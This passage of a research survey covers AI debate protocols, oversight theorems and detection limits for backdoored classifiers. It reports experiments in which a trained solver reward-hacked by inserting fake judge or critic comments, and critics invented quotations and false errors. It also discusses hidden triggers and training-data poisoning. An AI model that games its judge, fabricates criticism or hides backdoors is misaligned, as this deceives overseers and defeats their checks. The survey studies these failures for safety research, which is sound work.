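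The calculation changes if Alice planted the bug and knows that it is in the seventh function. She can say that Bob's 90% for that function is too high and gain 0.9 of the stake by exposing her own bug. The theorem deals with this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy. He can show trial estimates to a copy of her and see which one she disputes. If she disputes the estimate for the seventh function, he lowers it to zero and she gains nothing. She can profit from knowing about the bug only by acting on that knowledge, which shows Bob where the bug is. But Bob needs to be able to run her, which an outside company that defends its code with a private model is unlikely to allow.

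### Why a truthful Alice gets paid

Bob could also lie by saying that a working pull request is broken. The rules can protect Alice only if there is an argument that small errors can't overturn. In the July 2026 version, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. With ρ = 4, errors of at most 5 percentage points in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most 20 points.

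The stakes then grow by the same factor, ρ. Take a debate with ρ = 4, two rounds of splitting and an opening reward of one point. Alice's claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of zero, which denies her the opening point. To stay consistent, he has to be wrong by at least 25 points about some subclaim, and then by at least 6.25 points about some part of that subclaim. Alice knows the right answers, so she always follows the largest error. Sooner or later either Bob switches to the truth or a person imposes it:

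| When the truth comes out | Stake in points | Bob's remaining error | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Second round | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| Final human check | 64 | 6.25% | 4 |

Lying saves Bob one point but loses him at least four, no matter when he stops. His best strategy is to tell the truth, which leaves Alice with her one point.

### The theorems

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate with d rounds, each of which splits a claim into q subclaims. They measure payoffs in units of the final stake, so the honest reward of one point out of 64 becomes 1/ρ^(d+1).

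The completeness theorem guarantees that an honest Alice receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. This requires that her argument is ρ-stable and that she knows the right answer to every subclaim in it. If each condition fails for at most a fraction γ of claims, the guarantee holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

The soundness theorem limits what any Alice can earn, honest or not. For every strategy of hers and every margin η, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

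(share of claims she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

This Bob is a circuit with O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) gates, where n is the length of the claim in bits and each gate may consult Alice's strategy. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making her argument fragile or her subclaims impossibly hard.

Together, the theorems make honesty Alice's best strategy. Suppose each completeness condition fails for at most 1% of claims, the margin η is 1% of the honest reward, and training leaves each side's payoff short of its best possible payoff by at most 1% of the honest reward. The proof then implies that Alice answers more than 95% of claims correctly. If Bob is well trained, her average payoff is also a useful sign of whether training has worked, since it can approach the honest reward only if she is nearly always right. Against a weak Bob, she might earn just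 as much by lying.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as not much greater than Alice's, because the size of his circuit doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are. But with realistic numbers, such as ten subclaims per split, two rounds, a claim of 10,000 bits and a margin of 1% of the honest reward, the bound on his circuit is about 2 × 10²² gates, ignoring constants. Each extra subclaim per split multiplies that by about eight. A real estimator might need far fewer gates, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

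### What the 2026 version corrected

The first version, from June 2025, defined stability differently. It required the conclusion to survive small errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, his estimates for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, his estimates for each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the new version's last three authors, found the error.

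The difference matters when mistakes occur together. Suppose a pull request counts as working if most of ten test results are valid, and all ten are. Bob could give each result a 10% chance of being invalid, independently of the others. The conclusion fails only if at least five are invalid, which would have a probability of about 0.16%. Or he could give a 10% chance that all ten are invalid together. Each result still has a 10% chance of being invalid, but the conclusion now fails 10% of the time.

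The old definition excluded the second strategy because it involves a huge conditional error: once Bob hears that the first result is invalid, he is certain that the second is too. The new definition includes this strategy, so ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims. The 2025 theorem assumed ρ = 1/2, which meant that errors at least halved at every level. Under the new definition, errors can grow at every level, and the stakes have to grow as well.

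Correlated evidence is a separate problem. The 2025 paper proposed making arguments stable by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence, but warned that the protocol can't check independence. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* calculates how serious this could be. If ten tests all rely on the same misreading of the specification, they are wrong together, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. With a correlation of just 0.01 between the errors, no number of tests is worth more than 100 independent ones.

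### Estimates that look like the truth to Alice

Bob can hold his own even when he can't answer the subclaims, because his estimates don't have to be right. Alice just has to be unable to distinguish them from the truth, on average over the claims that come up.

The proof constructs such a Bob by starting with one who gives every combination of answers the same probability. It then looks for a small test, built from Alice's choices, that comes out differently on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities than on the true answers. If there is one, the proof shifts his probabilities to shrink the difference and looks again. This is a form of gradient descent, whose standard guarantees limit the number of corrections. The limit depends on the number of possible combinations and on δ, the largest difference the proof allows, but not on how hard the subclaims are. The proof leaves errors in Bob's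 estimates if Alice couldn't exploit them.

Her average reward per round is then less than 2δ. If the judge used the true answers instead of drawing from Bob's probabilities, her average reward would change by less than δ, because the reward is itself one of the tests. With true answers, she could gain only the gap between the truth about the current subclaim and Bob's estimate of it. She chose that subclaim and the direction of the error, so if she could expect to gain from the gap, her choice would be another test that distinguishes Bob's answers from the truth. Her average gain from the gap is therefore also less than δ.

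Indistinguishability protected Snoogle because the auditor had to tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one and couldn't. Here it protects Bob, the honest debater, because the rules require Alice to tell his estimates from the truth, and her inability to find the bug lets him win.

### Finding an estimator

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can build him by following it. Every correction compares his estimates with the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their construction cannot be run. In practice, training would have to find Bob using the results of debates and a limited number of human checks.

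Debaters may be unable to learn a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* and note that most theoretical work on debate has ignored it. They study a simpler debate in which the debaters don't know the judge's rule and must learn it from verdicts. In some cases, debaters who try to beat each other can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts also cause more mistakes than false labels do in ordinary learning, where k false labels add roughly k mistakes. For any constant D above 1, they construct a debate that takes D mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, but at least on the order of D × k when k verdicts are wrong. These results don't apply directly to prover-estimator debate, which has different rules and rewards.

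The first attempt to train the actual protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights to debate multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger models stood in for the human judge. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did not clearly improve either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave estimates close to 50% at every level, although it could read the passage.

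That result is stronger evidence about the models than about the protocol. A prover that can't break a question into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the framework. They also didn't include any arguments with hidden flaws, which are the reason for having an estimator. But their estimator learned from the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims, an advantage it would lack in real use, and it still didn't improve reliably.

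The soundness theorem constructs a successful Bob for one particular Alice, so he may have to change whenever she does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

His guarantee also holds only on average over many claims. This may be enough for training, where the aim is to make lying unprofitable, but it is weak protection against someone who needs only one bad pull request approved. Suppose Alice plants a bug in one of every 1,000 pull requests and is honest about the rest. With a margin of 1%, the theorem allows her up to 100.9% of the honest reward, so it doesn't guarantee that planting the bug lowers her reward.

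### Who loses when nobody can find the bug

Prover-estimator debate puts the burden of proof on Alice, who made the claim. With Snoogle's classifier, changing the burden of proof only exchanged one kind of error for another, but if a pull request works and Alice can support it with a stable argument, she earns a reward that she couldn't earn by obfuscating.

Alice may lose a true argument if it is fragile. Suppose all ten functions are correct and essential, and each has ten essential parts. Bob can say that the pull request fails, give each function a 90% chance of being correct, and then give each part of the chosen function a 99% chance. These estimates are consistent with each other. With the stakes from the table, he loses 64 × 0.01, or 0.64 points, at the final human check, which is less than the opening point he saved. After ten rounds of splitting, a truthful Alice would earn about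 0.0004 points, hardly more than a liar would.

Raising the stakes tenfold per round instead of fourfold would make Bob honest again. But after ten rounds, the honest reward would be only 1/10¹¹ of the final stake. A signal that small is hard to train on, and Bob might do just as well looking for bugs by picking one of the 10¹⁰ smallest parts at random.

Barnes objected on these grounds in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post. The theorem does improve on ignoring all suspect arguments, because it identifies a class of long arguments that a judge can safely accept. But that class excludes proofs that need every step, however well Alice understands them.

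For a pull request, she can often do better by supplying overlapping tests than by insisting that every function is perfect. The conclusion then survives if a few of the tests turn out to be worthless. Bob may doubt each test and still have to accept that together they make a strong case. But he must give a probability to every combination of results. Ten tests have 1,024 combinations, and 99 have more than 10²⁹, far too many to write down.

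## A survey of ninety-nine papers, and a claim that no trigger exists

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob can deal with 99 pieces of evidence without estimating how likely any of them is to be true. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors or picks one piece of evidence at random and challenges it.

In the example, Alice is an AI agent that did a social science study. Her analysis depends on a statistical assumption, which she says is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers on the subject. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

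Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers, or two thirds, support her. If the majority doesn't, at most 49 papers do, so she must have lied about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a lie. Li and colleagues give this minimum as 1/4, the value it approaches as the number of papers grows. Bob can make ten random picks without knowing anything about the papers, and they would find a lie about 95% of the time.

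If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single lie is enough to give her a false majority. Checking one of those 50 papers at random would find the lie only 2% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules let him object instead that her argument is too sensitive. Both sides agree on a sensitivity limit beforehand, and Alice loses immediately if her argument exceeds it. With a limit of 4, she needs at least 66 supporting papers out of 99.

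### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. According to *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026), Tal introduced it in 2013.

A sensitive block is a group of Alice's answers that reverses her conclusion if all the answers in the group change. When she claims 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. A simple measure would count how many blocks fit side by side without sharing a paper. Three groups of 17 fit into 66, with 15 papers left over. The fractional version lets the blocks overlap and gives each block B a weight w_B, as long as the blocks containing any one paper have a total weight of at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

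maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B

subject to w_B ≥ 0, and Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain answer i, for every i

Spreading the weight evenly over all groups of 17 gives a total of 66/17, or about 3.88.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same best value. In the terms of *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016), the first program packs blocks together and the second one hits them. The dual puts a weight tᵢ on each answer instead of on each block, and uses as little weight as possible:

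minimise Σ tᵢ over all answers i

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0, and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the answers in B, for every sensitive block B

For the survey, the best solution puts 1/17 on each of the 66 papers, which again adds up to 3.88.

Bob picks answer i with probability equal to its weight tᵢ divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would give the true conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

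Bob need not ask about every answer with equal probability. Suppose the assumption also requires that Alice's data come from a random sample. One lie about the sample is then enough to mislead the judge, and so are 17 lies about the papers. The dual puts a weight of 1 on the sample and 1/17 on each paper, for a total of 4.88. Bob therefore asks about the sample about 20% of the time and about each paper 1.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues require a robust computation to withstand any small set of wrong answers, which excludes an argument like this. Li and colleagues can accept it because Bob checks the most important answer more often.

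Sensitivity is much higher when a conclusion needs every subclaim to be true (a logical AND). Each answer is then a sensitive block by itself, so an AND over N true subclaims has a sensitivity of N.

| Rule | Alice's answers | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 99 yes | 1.98 | at least 51% |
| Majority of 99 | 66 yes | 3.88 | at least 26% |
| Majority of 99 | 50 yes | 50 | at least 2% |
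| All 99 required | 99 yes | 99 | at least 1% |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this quantity equals the ρ in their definition of a stable argument, so the new protocol accepts the same arguments as prover-estimator debate. The calculation is easy for a vote because the papers on each side are interchangeable. For an arbitrary rule over 99 subclaims, the dual could have up to 2⁹⁹ constraints, too many to write down.

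### Several levels of evidence

The judge may not be able to tell whether a paper is correct, so Alice may have to break that subclaim down too. At each level, she gives subclaims and answers, and Bob checks their sensitivity and picks one at random for the next level. At the last level, the judge checks the chosen subclaim directly.

If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, a lie at the top survives each random pick with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Bob therefore catches a false claim with a probability of at least

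1/ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in one debate. An honest Alice never loses, so the two sides can repeat the debate and the judge can reject her claim the first time she loses. After 293 debates, Bob has at least a 99% chance of having caught a false claim. In general, Li and colleagues repeat the debate on the order of ρᵈ log n times so that the chance of missing a false claim shrinks polynomially with the problem size, n.

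Checking everything would take much longer, because splitting each claim into 99 subclaims over three levels produces 970,299 final subclaims. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through the whole collection. In the new protocol, an honest Alice gives 297 answers per debate, 99 at each level.

The guarantee holds for every individual claim, while prover-estimator debate protects Bob only on average. If Alice lies about one study in a thousand, Bob catches her on that study as reliably as if she lied about all of them. He also doesn't need a copy of Alice, because his odds depend only on the argument he is given. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

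The theorem assumes that the judge is a fixed table of answers, which an honest Alice can match every time. This assumption matters a great deal over hundreds of debates. If a real judge wrongly ruled against a true subclaim 1% of the time, at random, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. The judge could tolerate a few losses, but a liar might lose only about 2.5% of debates. That is about seven losses in 293, compared with about three for an honest Alice, so the judge would need more debates to tell the two apart reliably.

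### Why a cleverer opponent would not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what the judge thinks is to ask. They treat the honest opponent and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims, can question Alice without a time limit, and can ask for m human judgments. The same kind of merger also limits debates about Snoogle's classifier.

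In the survey, no way of choosing which paper to examine can guarantee a better chance of catching Alice than Bob's random pick. Suppose a checker can examine one of the 66 papers. However it chooses, the 17 papers it is least likely to examine have at most a 17 in 66 chance between them. Let those 17 be the unsound ones. Alice answers every question as she would if all 66 were sound, so the checker notices nothing unless it examines one of the 17. Bob's random pick catches her with probability 17 in 66.

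The general proof by Li and colleagues starts with the probability that the checker asks about each final subclaim. These probabilities add up to at most m. The proof then picks a sensitive block at random, with probability proportional to its weight w_B. If the whole argument has sensitivity R, each subclaim has at most a 1/R chance of being in the block. On average, the checker therefore has at most an m/R chance of asking about at least one subclaim in the block, so for some block its chance is no higher than m/R. Changing the answers in that block makes the claim false, but the checker sees a difference only if it asks about one of them.

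Sensitivities multiply from level to level. If each of d steps has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the whole argument has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ, provided that no two final subclaims ask the judge the same question. For every checker, there is then a way to make the claim false such that

|Pr[checker accepts the true claim] − Pr[checker accepts the false one]| ≤ m/ρᵈ

With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, a checker that is right 99% of the time in both cases needs at least 63 judgments. Li and colleagues' protocol needs 293 for the same confidence, so it could be improved by at most a constant factor.

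### "None of these inputs is a trigger"

Li and colleagues do not discuss backdoors, so applying their bound to Snoogle's classifier takes a separate calculation. Suppose Snoogle defends the claim that none of N possible applications is a trigger. Suppose also, in the bank's favor, that the judge can examine any one application and tell for certain whether it is a trigger.

The claim is an AND over N subclaims, so its sensitivity is N. Splitting it differently doesn't change that. If N is 2⁴⁰, Snoogle can list all the applications at once, halve the list 40 times, or divide it into 1,024 parts four times. The sensitivities multiply to 2⁴⁰ in all three cases.

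That is about 1.1 trillion applications, the number of ways to fill in 40 low-order bits. With a million checks, the checker's advantage is at most

10⁶/2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000009

or less than one in a million. If the judge accepts 95% of clean classifiers, Snoogle can place a trigger where the judge still accepts at least 94.9999% of the time. The signature hidden in the payslip takes 512 bits, so the real list would have at least 2⁵¹² entries.

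For the claim that no trigger exists, an auditor working alone does just as well as the debate. If there is one trigger, testing a million different applications at random finds it with probability exactly 10⁶/2⁴⁰. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved a similar limit for an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier replies. When a suitable random hash function decides which inputs are triggers, and each input has probability ε of being one, m queries hit a trigger with probability at most mε.

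The opposite claim, that a trigger exists, is easy to judge if a debater can name one. The claim "this application is a trigger" has a sensitivity of 1, and a single check settles it. The broader claim that some application on the list is a trigger also has a sensitivity of 1 once the debater names one, because every sensitive block must include that application. Here, though, neither debater will name one, because Snoogle is withholding the trigger it has and the honest opponent doesn't have one.

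In the debate about the whole list, with a sensitivity limit of 4, or even 4 million, Snoogle loses as soon as Bob objects, but so does an honest company with a clean classifier. Raising the limit to 2⁴⁰ lets both through, and Bob then has about one chance in a trillion of catching Snoogle in each debate. With a practical limit, the protocol is safe because it never certifies a backdoored classifier, but it can't certify a clean one either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same outcome for unstable arguments in prover-estimator debate and describe it as erring on the side of safety.

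An honest company could defend a weaker claim, such as that fewer than 1% of the applications on the list are triggers. If that were false, at least 1% of its answers would be wrong, so the sensitivity is about 100. About 300 random checks would catch a false claim 95% of the time. However, the claim is also true of Snoogle's classifier, whose triggers are far rarer. It also gives the bank little protection, because Snoogle's customers will submit triggers on purpose. Srivastava distinguishes between how often triggers turn up in testing and in use.

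### When the opponent can read the weights

The bound counts only questions, so it holds even for a checker with unlimited computing power. But it assumes that each judgment reveals nothing about the others, and someone who reads the classifier's weights may learn about a trillion applications at once. In the plain signature backdoor, an opponent who finds the block that checks signatures has refuted Snoogle's claim about all 2⁵¹² settings without testing any of them.

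Only cryptography stops such a reader in the cases of the Fourier-feature backdoor and the obfuscated networks. That protection is less secure than the query bound, because a fast algorithm for lattice problems could expose the Fourier-feature key but would not help a checker who can only ask about one application at a time.

In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, cryptography only stops outsiders from finding pairs of distant inputs with nearly the same output; it isn't what hides the tampering. Clean networks of this kind also contain such pairs, so the claim that none exists is false even for an honest company, and the judge should reject it.

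Cryptography doesn't protect every kind of backdoor from a reader. Many attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever an input satisfies a secret rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the rule affects training only through the labels on those examples. If ordinary training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and learn it too. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

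Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using two secret rules of the same form. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as they got more data. When recovering the secret meant solving a problem related to Learning With Errors, both stayed at chance. A planter who wants cryptographic protection must therefore plant the flaw another way, such as through the weights themselves or the random numbers used in training, as Snoogle did.

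Reading the weights doesn't supply the labelled examples, however. They might come from an investigation after an attack, or from people paid to probe the model. An opponent who has them can already win the debate about the list, since a single known trigger on it proves Snoogle's claim false. Learning the rule would be more useful to the bank afterwards, for blocking triggers it hasn't seen.

### Getting past the limit

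Li and colleagues suggest two ways to improve their protocol, which uses very little of Bob's ability because he only has to understand the structure of the argument. A better protocol might draw on his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or exploit the limits on her computing power. They don't say how to do either, and their lower bound already holds for an honest opponent of any ability, as long as human judgment remains a black box.

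The other way is to use the computation's code. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that by rewriting a computation as polynomials, a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, with no opponent. But the verifier needs the code, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code behind a person's judgment.

Chen and colleagues use a less drastic relaxation, which allows the conclusion to depend on every answer but requires the source of the answers to be a polynomial of low degree. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all her questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, asks for the values of both polynomials there, and checks with one query that the answer fits the question. Two different polynomials of limited degree can agree at only a few points, so even one false answer makes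 the check fail at almost every point. With a million questions and a source of degree 10, a false answer can pass the check at no more than about ten million points. If the judge picks from 2¹²⁸ points, the chance of picking one of those is about 3 in 10³².

This works for a database, because anyone can compute a polynomial that passes through all its entries, but not for a loan officer, because most random points don't correspond to any application a person could read.

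Unlike a loan officer, a classifier comes with code. If the bank replaces "is a trigger" with a property that a program can test, such as whether the classifier changes its answer when one low-order bit flips, a company could use the techniques behind IP = PSPACE to prove that none of the 2⁴⁰ applications has that property. The claim is still an AND, but the bank could check the proof quickly without an honest opponent. With the known methods, the company's work is roughly proportional to the number of applications, so a trillion applications would take a lot of computation but would be possible. No company could produce the proof for the 2⁵¹² settings of a hidden signature, even if the classifier were clean.

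## Planted errors argued over by language models

Most experiments with language models use simpler debates than these protocols. One model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The researchers know the truth because they planted an error or have a test hidden from the models, so they can count the errors the judge misses and the sound solutions it rejects.

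A critic can improve the judge's verdicts because it has seen something the judge hasn't, because it is better at the task, or because their argument exposes an error that neither would have found alone. Only the third would give the bank a reason to hold a debate, because its auditor can have the same access and ability as the honest opponent.

### Wrong programs and wrong puzzle answers

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave strong models 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The errors were the models' own rather than planted, and hidden answers or program tests showed which solutions were wrong. A critic running on the same model as the solver then assessed each solution and could agree with it. The judge, a weaker model from the same family, saw the problem, the solution and the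 critique, and the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on right and wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all is 60.8% accurate but scores only 0.378. In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics and compared what the judge achieved with different amounts of argument:

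| Task | Solver and critic / judge | Solution only | Plus solver's defence | Plus one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
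| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in five of these eight cases because they compare its scores with those of a judge who has read the solver's defence of its own answer. That defence can mislead the judge. With gpt-oss on mathematics, it lowered the score from 0.750 to 0.682, and the full debate only brought it back to 0.746. Compared with a judge who reads the solution alone, debate raised the score by 0.05 to 0.19 in four cases, made almost no difference in three, and lowered it by 0.05 in one, with the weakest judge on mathematics.

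In the three successful cases on code and logic, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often when it heard the critic as well as the solver's defence than when it heard the defence alone. It rejected right solutions about as often in both conditions, so the critic didn't just make it more likely to reject any solution.

The critic's ability seems to explain these gains better than the exchange of arguments does. Elasky and colleagues found that removing every rebuttal left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in those three cases. On code, the judge still scored lower than with debate when the extra computation went to a second adviser who defended an answer. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge's score then came within 0.03 of the critic's. A bank with access to such a critic could just use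 it as the auditor.

It is less clear whether the judges checked the critic's arguments or just followed them. In the successful cases, at least 91% of the correct verdicts after a full debate included the judge's own check. For gpt-oss on code, the figure fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. But these figures leave out the judge's mistakes. In the June results, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic. They also accepted a reader's objection that a critic that may agree with the solver isn't really an opponent.

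### Errors inserted into proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target grade between 0 and 7 and added flaws, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that would lower the score to that grade. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs. Their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. No single model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even with a correct solution, a marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 attempts. Without the solution and the scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

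A model then wrote a defence of each possible grade. The same model judged how fair each defence was, over 16 rounds that concentrated on the most promising grades. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.50 with the best alternative method to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 0.41 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. Qwen's grades went from nearly two points too high on average to about one point too low, so it caught more flaws partly by giving lower grades overall.

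The advocates in this experiment were no more knowledgeable or capable than the judge, and the alternatives also had 16 attempts. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that arguing for particular grades helps in itself, though the eight defences took some extra computation and six problems are very few. But the advocates never answered each other and one model played every part, so an auditor could run the same procedure alone.

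Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, also used a single model, GPT-5.2, throughout. They collected 195 answers to 58 hard competition problems; 58 of the answers were right and 137 were wrong. Five copies of the model, each with different instructions for checking, debated each answer for up to five rounds, and the system accepted the answer if at least three copies found that the evidence supported it. On average, the system accepted 3.0 wrong answers and rejected 21.0 right ones, while a single judge accepted 24.7 wrong answers and rejected 27.7 right ones.

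The debate used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one. Voting alone could explain much of the improvement. If five copies of the single judge made independent errors, requiring three votes would cut wrong acceptances from 24.7 to about 6, but would still leave about 27 wrong rejections. Real copies tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would probably help less than this. Cheng and colleagues didn't test voting alone, so we don't know how much the exchange contributed.

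Shared mistakes are a problem for any debate between copies of the same model. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing research-level proofs, reports that a verifier built on the same model as the prover often missed subtle flaws, even when it ran in a separate session.

### Training a solver against a critic

A critic may be more useful during training, when a solver can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics and rewarded it when a weaker judge accepted its answers. They used the true answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and it did so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. The judge accepted more and more solutions while accuracy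 fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received the share of the reward that the solver did not. The judge saw the solution and a short critique, but neither player's private reasoning. Its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the true answers determined the reward.

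Kenton and colleagues also planted errors by telling the solver to give wrong final answers. At first it did, though it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction with or without a critic, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. With a critic, the judge again stayed reliable for longer. A solver that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

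In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a safety research group, imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair. On programming problems, selecting the judge's top-scoring solutions lowered accuracy, but adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference.

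Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic didn't help and concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. This may not conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result, because selection can only find tricks the model already produces, while training can teach it new ones. Arcadia Alignment also couldn't rule out a small benefit from better critiques, since its main experiment had 28 problems.

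The study tested whether debates helped only because they contained more text. A solver allowed to think for as long as the longest debate still did worse than debate on programming problems and ARC puzzles. On formal proofs in the language Lean, the extra thinking was more useful, and letting the solver reply to the critic lowered accuracy.

### Critics that invent errors

A debating critic gets more reward when the judge rejects a solution, so it has a reason to raise false alarms. Kenton and colleagues set no word limits in their first runs, and the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the reward favoured attacking them.

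When the judge was weakened by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely said that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to the level achieved with the ordinary judge. This is the best evidence in these studies that the exchange itself can help, although the reply mostly corrected problems that the critic had caused.

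Honest critics can lose credibility too. Arcadia Alignment gave its critics no private space to think, so they often gave the judge reason to distrust them by listing and withdrawing several supposed flaws before they reached a real one.

Another approach trains the solver to resist bad criticism. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a helpful critic points out the error in a wrong solution, and a misleading critic invents an error in a correct one. The solver must decide whether to revise its answer without knowing which critic it faces.

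Prover-verifier games train the judge instead. Kirchner and colleagues used one in 2024 to make a model's solutions easier for a small verifier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates finding an answer from explaining it. A solver finds the answer, a faithful translator writes a convincing proof of it, and a sneaky translator writes a convincing proof of a wrong one. The sneaky translator is given the true answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to tell sound proofs from misleading ones using labelled examples. The bank couldn't train a verifier this way to recognise Snoogle's triggers because it has no labelled examples of them.

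### People and models as judges

Debate may help people more than it helps models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known technologies, one true and one false. The debaters had no sources that the judge lacked. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, who might be defending either statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

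The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is still close to guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

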